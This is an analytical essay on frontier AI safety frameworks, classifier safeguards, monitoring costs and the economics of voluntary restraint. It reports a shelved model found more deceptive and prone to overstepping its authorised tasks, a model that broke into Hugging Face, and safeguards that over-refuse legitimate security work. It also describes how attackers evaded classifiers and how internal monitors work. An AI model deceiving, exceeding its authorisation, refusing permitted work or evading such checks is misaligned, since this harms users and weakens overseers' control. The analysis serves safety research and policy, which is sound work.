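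OpenAI wanted the new version of its framework to cover training as well as deployment and to bring monitoring, alignment and security together. It said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The old version has only a few general sentences on safeguards during development, so the company had good reason to revise it. OpenAI did not wait for the new text before declaring that Astra had crossed the old threshold, though a rewrite at that moment could have helped it avoid an inconvenient rule.

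OpenAI had replaced the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework as its document under California's law, so even a clear breach of its promise in the Preparedness Framework to halt development would not obviously break that law.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing alignment threshold

OpenAI's next major safety decision was about alignment rather than dangerous capability. On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to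 do.

The 2025 framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities but none for its alignment. Good alignment is only one of several ways to argue that a model rated High is safe. OpenAI can also argue that the model can't act autonomously, that monitoring would catch it in time, or that it lacks the access it would need to do harm. A badly aligned model could therefore still qualify for release if it were monitored well enough.

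GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have received the same Critical rating as the versions before and after it. OpenAI would then have needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, including harm from the model's own actions. The framework therefore gave OpenAI grounds to withhold the model, but no score or test result required it to. OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before staff could use them widely as coding agents. Those tests are closer to a threshold, but they governed use inside the company, and OpenAI's descriptions of them include no pass mark.

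The decision was therefore an added restriction, like Anthropic's on Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave up a planned product as a result. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, its critics would have had no published alignment standard to judge the release against.

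## What stricter safeguards cost and when they are worth it

OpenAI shelved a planned product, GPT-6.1 Astra, out of caution, but this is rare. The usual drawbacks of stricter safeguards are that screening uses computing power and blocks some harmless work by mistake. Developers have measured the computing power fairly well, but have published much less about the blocked work.

### How the classifiers work

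*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, which are trained on synthetic conversations about permitted and forbidden topics. The researchers varied these conversations by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks.

They trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the user's request. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the answer stops there.

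That level largely determines how much harmless work the system blocks. A strict prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, but it refused about 44% of traffic from Claude's website. A later version, with recalibrated levels and many more examples of harmless topics, still stopped 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

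That version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Attackers found ways around a system that reads requests and answers separately. They scattered a forbidden question through computer code, or had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. This was harder to get around but 50% more expensive to run.

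Adding a small first check reduced the compute needed, because it passed only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Traffic refused |
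| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the figure in the first paper, the newest system adds less than 1%. Comparing 0.38% with 0.05% overstates the newest system's improvement in refusals, because the previous generation was already down to 0.073%. The security figure in the last row is imprecise because it rests on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

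### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

Monitoring the model for misbehaviour adds far more overhead. In August 2026, OpenAI reported an overhead of roughly 20% for its internal monitoring, though this varied widely between kinds of work. The system starts with lightweight detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of events. An agent can work for hours, so the investigators have much more to read than a classifier screening a chat about chemistry.

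The 20% figure is relative to the computing power used for the monitored work, so Constantin (2026) exaggerates in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If the monitored work took up a third of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add about 7% to the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the estimate reflects internal research costs, so it doesn't show how much monitoring adds to the cost of serving customers.

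OpenAI gave no figure for its other security work that summer, but wrote that it had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Whose work gets interrupted

Refusals are not spread evenly, so an overall refusal rate of 0.05% can mean a much higher rate in some fields. If one request in 200 concerned advanced biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, the classifiers would refuse one in ten of them. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

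First-hand accounts from biologists are hard to find, so how much the safeguards hinder their work is largely unknown. Security researchers have complained a great deal, partly because their work looks so much like an attacker's. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

Developers often send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI rerouted flagged traffic to GPT-5.2 and expected this to affect "a very small portion" of all traffic. It initially applied some checks to whole accounts, so users could lose access to the newer model until they verified their identity. Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, but users need to know about the switch. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed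 a notice.

The interruptions that OpenAI expected with Astra are worse for some users than for others. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company runs Astra through its own software, the task stops. That is worse for anyone who leaves agents working unattended.

Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with Claude Fable 5 after the US government's June order. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the company's new classifier blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order in over 99% of cases, but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

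Even before that change, researchers had found Fable 5 hard to use. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, said users were moved to the weaker model just for requesting secure code. If that was typical, the safeguard discouraged people from asking for secure code, a habit that makes software safer.

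In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for simple security problems in the engineer's own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows security research on one's own systems. It adds that this was one person's experience, though a widely shared one, and that the engineer didn't name the Claude model involved.

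The most serious reported case comes from Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. According to *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece from Cisco's security research group, Talos, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work. Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. It was able to switch because its business is hosting such models, which most victims of an attack don't do.

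These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people who are never refused have no reason to write about it. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the filters barely affected them because they used AI only for preparatory work, such as explaining unfamiliar code.

### How well trusted access repairs the damage

OpenAI's tests of Astra with and without Daybreak Blue suggest that a user with trusted access may lose little to the safeguards. But many people never apply for that access, have to wait for it, or can't accept its conditions.

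Anthropic has widened eligibility for the programme. *Real-time cyber safeguards* lists independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters among those who may apply for Defense Access, one of three access levels. Companies that use Claude through the API or an Enterprise plan can apply for any level. According to an earlier version of the page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the programme is free, but applicants must let Anthropic retain their data.

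This last condition is a serious obstacle for some researchers. An unknown software flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before a fix exists. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article drawing on TechCrunch interviews, reports that this is why the security company Crowdfense prefers to find and exploit flaws with models on its own computers. The product engineer objected to the same condition, to handing over an identity document, and to waiting several working days for an answer that might be no.

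Verification can be quicker than that. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes losing access to Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and going through verification the same day. But even a day is too long for a company that discovers during a break-in that its model won't help.

Antipov reports that even verified users may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, so they spend time rewording requests. Trusted access also does little for ordinary programmers, who don't think of themselves as security professionals and may not know that a filter is blocking help that would make their product safer. More precise classifiers would help them more, but Anthropic has called it "a major challenge" to make cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough.

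### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the model has passed the threshold, *L* the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the total cost of the safeguards to everyone. Applying the safeguards prevents expected harm of *pL*, so they are worth applying when *pL* > *C*, or when *p* is above the break-even probability *C*/*L*.

The trial of Heron, the invented model discussed earlier, found an uplift of 10 points, plus or minus 22. The threshold is 20. If the trial is the only evidence, there is about an 18% chance that Heron's true uplift is 20 points or more. In this example, Heron will be on sale for six months, and the safeguards will cost $50 million over that time in computing power and lost work.

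To estimate *L*, suppose a model past the threshold adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $400 billion in damage, and the safeguards would stop half of such attacks. Then *L* = 0.001 × $400 billion × 0.5 = $200 million. The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, and 1 in 100 might be equally defensible.

| Added chance of an attack | *L* | Break-even probability | Expected harm prevented at *p* = 18% | Apply the safeguards? |
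| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | 25% | $36 million | No |
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | 2.5% | $360 million | Yes |

A tenfold change in *L* reverses the decision even though the test results are identical in both rows. Developers publish a great deal about *p* but very little about *L*, which matters just as much.

*L* includes only the harm the safeguards prevent. If attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, *L* is small however dangerous the activity is. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argues that refusals push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models, which criminals can use anyway. His argument is good for everyday security work but weaker for abilities like Astra's attacks on hardened systems, where a lead of even a few months over open-weight models gives defenders time to fix their software.

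The same arithmetic shows how large *L* must be relative to *C* for a developer's rule for doubtful cases to be right. In Heron's example, a rule-out test requires safeguards until *p* falls below roughly 2.5%, which is right if *L* is 40 times *C*. A positive-proof rule waits until *p* is above roughly 97.5%, which is right only if *L* is barely larger than *C*. Preferring positive proof for weapons safeguards therefore implies that their burden is almost as great as the harm they would prevent, which is hard to believe of classifiers that add about 1% to computing costs.

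A developer's own estimate of *p* may also be too low. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it underestimated what the model could do.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rule adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. Suppose Heron's developer would bear 2% of the harm through lawsuits and lost business. Even when *L* is $2 billion, its share is $40 million. If it also pays the full $50 million for the safeguards, it would lose money by applying them even to a model it *knew* to be past the threshold. This is the main reason not to leave the decision to the developer's commercial interests.

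The developer doesn't bear all of *C* either. If a biologist loses an afternoon, the company loses nothing unless the biologist cancels a subscription. A company may therefore block too much if it worries mainly about scandal, or too little if it worries mainly about sales.

Using safeguards early also teaches the developer how to run them, a benefit that *pL* omits. During the attacks on Anthropic's 2025 prototype, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer, so one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Developers are better off discovering such an error before the model is dangerous. OpenAI likewise says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since GPT-5.3-Codex.

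This is a good argument for preparing early but a weaker one for blocking customers, because a developer can learn a lot without blocking anyone. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% figure in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers scored a month of real traffic without acting on it. A developer still needs people to attack the working system, but it can pay testers to do that.

Frequent false alarms can also make the safeguards less effective. The engineer whose work Claude abandoned finished it with GLM 5.3. When users leave, the developer can no longer see their requests, including any that would have revealed misuse. People who have seen a filter block requests for help with secure code may also stop believing that it blocks other requests for good reason.

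Finally, safeguards use the same staff and computers as other safety work. When OpenAI paused some of its Astra work in August, it prioritized moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems, which suggests that the pause had delayed some of that research too. If safeguards delay work that would have prevented more harm, that loss should be counted in *C*. It rarely is, because it's hard to estimate the value of research that didn't happen.

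A developer pays to build classifiers only once, so *C* is lower for the next model, which lowers the break-even probability. A company can therefore reasonably keep applying safeguards to later models on evidence that would not have justified building them.

### When better testing is worth the delay

A better test has value only if its result could change the decision. Suppose *L* is $2 billion, so Heron's developer turns the safeguards on at launch. A perfect test would have an 82% chance of showing that Heron is below the threshold, and the developer could then turn them off. If the result came immediately, the test would be worth 0.82 × $50 million = $41 million. No test is worth more than that for this decision.

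The test is worth less the longer it takes, because the safeguards cost money in the meantime. Narrowing Heron's margin to 5 points would take around 1,140 participants. At an invented $15,000 each, the trial would cost about $17 million. If it takes two of Heron's six months on sale, the developer can save at most two-thirds of $41 million, or $27 million, and the trial may pay for itself. If it takes four months, the developer can save at most $14 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it does better to skip the trial and leave the safeguards on.

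After six months, the result comes too late because Heron's successor has arrived. Much the same happened with the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, whose results appeared after several newer models. If the old model turns out to be past the threshold, a more capable successor almost certainly is too, but the safeguards are already on. Finding that the old model is below the threshold would have saved money, but that finding may not hold for the successor.

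A developer could instead hold the model back until the test is finished. This avoids both the risk and the false alarms, but a delay affects all of the model's users, while classifiers interrupt only a few. For a popular model, two months without sales would probably cost the developer far more than six months of screening.

Better testing is therefore worth most when the safeguards are expensive. If Heron's safeguards cost $1 billion instead of $50 million, as security against state-backed thieves might, an immediate perfect test would be worth 0.18 × ($2 billion − $1 billion) = $180 million. When safeguards cost that much, the developer should start the trial on an early version of the model, well before it has to decide whether to apply them.

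## What stricter safeguards tell regulators and competitors

The cost of a safeguard also affects how much outsiders can learn from a developer's decision to apply it. Any company can say it is careful, but the claim becomes credible when the company also pays for what economists call a costly signal, something a careless company would find too expensive to copy.

Suppose Heron's developer would gain $80 million if customers and regulators believed it was careful. Its safeguards cost $50 million, so that gain alone would justify them. A careless rival, with no classifiers or staff who know how to run them, would have to spend $120 million on the same protection. It would lose $40 million by copying, so outsiders who see the safeguards can infer that the developer is careful. If the rival could buy ready-made classifiers for $20 million, it would copy too, and outsiders could no longer tell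 the two apart.

As safeguards get cheaper, developers have more reason to use them, but using them is weaker evidence of a developer's character. For example, classifiers that add about 1% to computing costs provide good protection, but even a developer that cares little about safety might use them.

### What outsiders need to check

A precautionary rating consists of a label and a set of safeguards, and only the safeguards are expensive. A careless developer can write "we treat this model as High" as easily as a careful one. Before giving a developer credit for the rating, outsiders need to know:

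- whether the safeguards cover all of the model's traffic, including products that other companies build on it;
- whether they stop skilled attackers, which the UK AI Security Institute could not retest for ChatGPT agent before its launch;
- whether the developer has applied the whole tier, which was the point in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex;
- whether the safeguards are still running months later.

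Outsiders can test a developer's classifiers by attacking them, but someone has to be inside the company to check its controls against theft and how it monitors its own staff. Anthropic committed unilaterally to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei writes that this has begun. A careless developer would take a risk by granting such access, because the evaluators might discover what it had left out.

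### Going beyond the rules to invite stricter ones

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains why a company might want regulators to notice its extra effort. In the model, two firms make the same product and can use either a cheap, harmful method or a clean one. The first firm can use the clean method more cheaply than its rival. Both firms know whether the clean method is cheap or expensive, but the government doesn't. The first firm chooses a method before any rule exists. The government sees that choice and then decides whether to require the clean method from both firms.

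The model depends on three assumptions:

1. The first firm gains from the rule even if the clean method is expensive, because the rule hurts its rival more. The government therefore learns nothing if the firm merely says that the method is cheap.
2. The rule benefits society if the clean method is cheap and harms it if the method is expensive.
3. Without further information, the government thinks the method too likely to be expensive and would not impose the rule.

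In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the clean method costs the first firm either nothing extra or an eighth of the highest price any buyer would pay. It costs the rival a quarter of that price more than it costs the first firm. His formulas give the following profits, scaled so that each firm earns 100 when both use the harmful method.

| Methods in use | First firm, if clean is cheap | First firm, if clean is expensive | Rival, if clean is cheap | Rival, if clean is expensive |
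| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both harmful | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first firm clean | 100 | 56 | 100 | 127 |
| Both clean, by law | 156 | 127 | 25 | 14 |

If the clean method is expensive, the first firm loses 44 by adopting it early and gains 27 once the rule takes effect. Early adoption is then profitable only if the period under the rule counts for about 1.65 times as much as the period before it, for instance because it lasts longer. If it counts for less, only a firm with a cheap clean method will adopt it early. The government can then correctly infer from early adoption that the rule is affordable, and it imposes the rule.

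If the future counts for more than that, a firm with an expensive method will sometimes also adopt it early, hoping to mislead the government. Suppose the government initially sees a 20% chance that the method is cheap, and would regulate if the chance were above 50%. In Denicolò's main solution for this case, a firm with an expensive method adopts it early 25% of the time. An early adopter is then as likely to have an expensive method (0.8 × 0.25 = 20%) as a cheap one (20%), which leaves the government undecided. It regulates some of the time, and in some of those cases the rule does more harm than good.

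A developer with good classifiers resembles Denicolò's first firm. Regulators don't know how much screening costs or how many customers it drives away, and a company that sells a screened model for a year gives them evidence that the burden is manageable. But Denicolò's government knows how harmful the dirty method is and is unsure only about the cost of replacing it, while governments regulating AI are unsure about both the harm and the cost. A precautionary rating provides evidence about the cost but not about the danger, since the developer applies it because it can't tell whether the model is dangerous. A government that thinks safeguards are affordable but probably unnecessary has little reason to require them. This may be part of why Anthropic's ASL-3 decision persuaded so few people outside the company.

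The model also assumes that rivals' costs stay high. DuPont, one of Denicolò's examples, held patents on the substitutes for the chemicals it wanted the government to restrict. Anthropic, by contrast, published its classifier method, which lowers its rivals' costs. Anthropic may still have an advantage in engineering experience, but a company that mainly wanted to burden its competitors would probably have kept the method secret.

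### Going beyond the rules to avoid stricter ones

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about companies' motives. In their theory, people who want regulation have to organise to get it, and companies can restrain themselves just enough that organising is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose a law would give the public safeguards worth $100 million, and campaigners would have to spend $30 million to get it passed. The public's net gain would be $70 million. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth slightly more than that, nobody has a reason to campaign. The companies bear a lighter burden than the law would impose, and the public is no worse off than if the campaign had succeeded. This assumes that the public can judge what the voluntary safeguards are worth, and that companies won't remove them once the pressure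 fades. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, where outsiders can't see many of the safeguards and a company can rewrite its own policy.

Stanford GSB (2019) describes research by political scientists on firms that do more than regulations require in order to reduce support for stricter rules. Some studies find that consumers are too sensitive to price to reward responsible companies much, which is one reason to look for a political motive.

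| | Signalling | Pre-emption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What early action changes | The government's estimate of the cost | How much campaigners could still gain |
| Which companies act | Those with the cheapest safeguards | Often a whole industry with a shared interest |
| What they want | A stricter law for everyone | No law, or a milder one |
| What happens if it works | The government tightens the rules | The pressure for rules fades |

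These predictions are hard to test. As Denicolò points out, a strict law that follows voluntary action doesn't refute pre-emption, because the attempt may have failed or the law might otherwise have been even stricter. The requests companies make to lawmakers are better evidence than the laws that follow.

### What the companies have asked for

AI developers have a mixed record on safety legislation in California. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill and then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires companies to have a safety framework but lets them set their own thresholds.

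Both theories can explain SB 53. The leading developers had shown that publishing a framework was practical, and lawmakers then required it. But the law left the most important choices to the companies, as one would expect if voluntary frameworks had reduced the pressure for stricter rules. Lawmakers may also have lacked the expertise to write thresholds themselves.

By 2026, both companies were calling for further measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI suggested in June an international body that could slow AI development, days after Anthropic had called for the option to pause. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

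Amodei went furthest in his November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants from legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
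- Independent evaluators would get roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. It might take the form of a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second proposal would end the present system, in which developers set their own tiers. A developer could still have its own thresholds, but the government would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose this. Amodei also presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a "demonstration of our belief in these principles", which comes close to stating the signalling theory explicitly.

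But a company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by November. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The positions companies take on particular bills will be better evidence of their motives than their principles are, especially if a bill would let someone else set the thresholds.

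### How doubt turned into danger

Regulators and the public mostly learn about a rating from news reports and executives' posts, which often leave out the developer's doubt. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, wrote that the High rating meant ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. The article later quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak saying "we can't say for sure" that the model could do this. Nolan applied OpenAI's definition of High, which describes a model that has reached that level, to a model that might have reached it.

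The mistake was easy to make because Barak had also said that "the risk is very real", and a hurried reader will remember that statement rather than his other one. Both can be true, since a possible danger is still a risk.

The confusion over GPT-5.3-Codex started with a post by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the model "hits" High. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, printed the post beside OpenAI's caveat about the evidence and concluded that, in OpenAI's view, the model had crossed a new risk threshold. That conclusion was understandable, given Altman's post.

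If no attacks follow a series of exaggerated reports, officials may discount a later warning based on firm evidence. OpenAI's Astra rating in September 2026 was such a warning, and it came after more than a year of precautionary ratings on the same scale. Developers could reduce this problem by including the doubt in the rating's name, such as "possible High", so that a headline writer would have to remove it deliberately.

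### Does a danger rating sell the product?

Critics suspect that companies call their models dangerous because it makes the models sound powerful. Goldman's article shows how this can work. It first describes OpenAI pulling ahead of its rivals in coding, then explains that the same abilities make the model a security risk. In cybersecurity, ability and risk are hard to separate because a model that is good at finding software flaws is also good at programming. A High rating in biology is a less obvious selling point because few customers want help with viruses, though it may still suggest general scientific skill.

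If the label alone attracts customers, a careless developer has as much reason to use it as a careful one, perhaps more, so the label is not evidence of care. The safeguards themselves can still be evidence of care, because they block requests and delay sales, which a developer who only wanted publicity would have reason to avoid.

The companies' behaviour gives the advertising theory limited support. If danger ratings sold products, one would expect developers to apply them widely and publicise them. xAI announced no stricter tier for Grok 4, despite the model's strength in biology. OpenAI kept rating its cheaper models High, but in technical documents that few customers read. The theory fits flagship launches better, because executives publicise the rating themselves. Publicity probably affects how companies talk about their precautions more than whether they take them.

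In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei's calls for a slower pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, while preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting an estimated market of $30 trillion. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves its position. Karpf's point holds even if Amodei is sincere, and it is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. It is a weaker reason to reject the rules themselves, since a rule can be right even if the company proposing it benefits.

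### What competitors learn

A competitor can read the same precaution in different ways, depending on what the developer did.

A competitor may learn that *safeguards are feasible*. This is the most likely lesson from classifiers, because a competitor can see that a popular product runs with them and can read how they work. Amodei calls the effect he hopes for a "Race to the Top". He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff. But Amodei names no company or practice, and a company may be interested in a safeguard without being willing to pay for it.

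Competitors may learn from a Critical rating in cybersecurity that a rival is ahead. The rating shows that a model can do things they may not have thought possible yet, which could make them work faster. Openness about progress has the same drawback. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements in November and acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and welcomes this passage in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Amodei admits to a similar tension, in that a leading company can pull others towards better practices with more force but also speeds up the field by being ahead.

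Finally, a competitor may learn that *a rival has accepted a disadvantage*. A pause in training gives other developers time to catch up, and a limited release leaves customers for them to win. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported OpenAI's August pause. The next day, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own. Anthropic had less reason to stop because it had not had OpenAI's security incident. Still, OpenAI's pause did not immediately lead its closest competitor to show similar restraint.

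Competitors can most easily copy the precautions that demand the least of a developer. More demanding precautions reveal more about the developer's priorities, but they also give competitors more opportunity to gain an advantage.

### The price of holding back alone

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. This resembles a rule-out test for the whole industry. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

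OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). As evidence, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. Stanton adds that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones.

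In their reported statements, neither company quantified what it gave up. Both have a reason to stress the sacrifice, since a larger one is more impressive. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is holding back by choice or because of other constraints. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in the month of the pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage gives up less by pausing, because it can use the idle machines to serve customers. There is no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, and Pachocki had given a safety reason, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*,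 2026).

How much one developer's restraint can achieve depends on what its competitors want. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. Each will slow down once it trusts the other to do so, and one can create that trust by pausing even though this puts it at a disadvantage. If either would rather race even while the other slows down, the other's pause only helps the first get ahead, and both will slow down only under an enforceable rule.

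There are signs of the first situation. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff, according to Siddiqui, and Karpf notes that both Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing. But Amodei argues for law on the grounds that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. Even if most developers are willing to slow down, one may not be. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, OpenAI was likely to find it difficult to get all of them to agree.

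Even willing companies would need a common way to tell when they had reached a limit. OpenAI proposed measuring a model's perplexity before its later training, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

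Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that companies measure perplexity on their own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. He also warned that a limit on early training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same perplexity score, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Under a limit based only on perplexity, OpenAI could have gone from GPT-4o to o1 without triggering a check.

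OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the test for passing it, and according to The Rupture Brief, neither of its essays names an outside verifier. Kaplan called for evaluators inside the companies. Until someone independent can check the scores, a developer could promise to stop at a shared limit as easily as it can classify a model as High.

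## Factories and chemical makers that went beyond the rules

Environmental economists have studied over-compliance for decades, and their data are much better than anything available on AI. US factories have to report the pollution they release, so researchers can compare it with what the law allows and with what other factories release.

### Paper mills far below their limits

US paper mills have permits that limit how much pollution they may discharge into rivers and other waters. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. They tracked organic waste, which uses up the oxygen in water, and suspended solids. On average, the mills discharged 38% of the organic waste and 31% of the solids their permits allowed. In a typical month, about 1% of the mills broke a limit.

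Shimshack and Ward tested whether the threat of a fine affects even a mill that discharges only 38% of its limit. They looked at what happened after a state fined a different mill, which should make every mill in the state expect stricter enforcement. They compared each mill's discharges over the following year with its usual level, adjusting for season, nationwide changes and the mill's long-term trend.

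Discharges fell by about 7%, a large response to 39 fines with a median of $9,000. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already complying. At the lower end of the range, where mills discharged about 17% of their limit for organic waste, that share fell by 2.6 percentage points. Near the upper end, at about 75% of the limit, it fell by 4.1 points.

The study was observational, so something else might have changed in a state around the time of a fine. When Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines among the mills, the effect almost disappeared. That makes a nationwide cause unlikely, but a local one is harder to rule out.

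### Why a careful mill aims low

A mill can choose a target for its discharge but cannot control the exact amount. Its treatment plant relies on living microorganisms and often stands outdoors, so results vary with the temperature, the weather and the mix of waste, and discharge will exceed the target in some months. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose median discharge was below 50% of the limit.

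Suppose a mill may discharge up to 100 tonnes a month, and its discharges vary around the target it sets with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. Lowering the target by a tonne costs $50 a month. If the regulator acts on a violation, the fine and extra scrutiny cost the mill $200,000. The mill thinks the regulator acts on 5% of violations, so it expects each one to cost $10,000.

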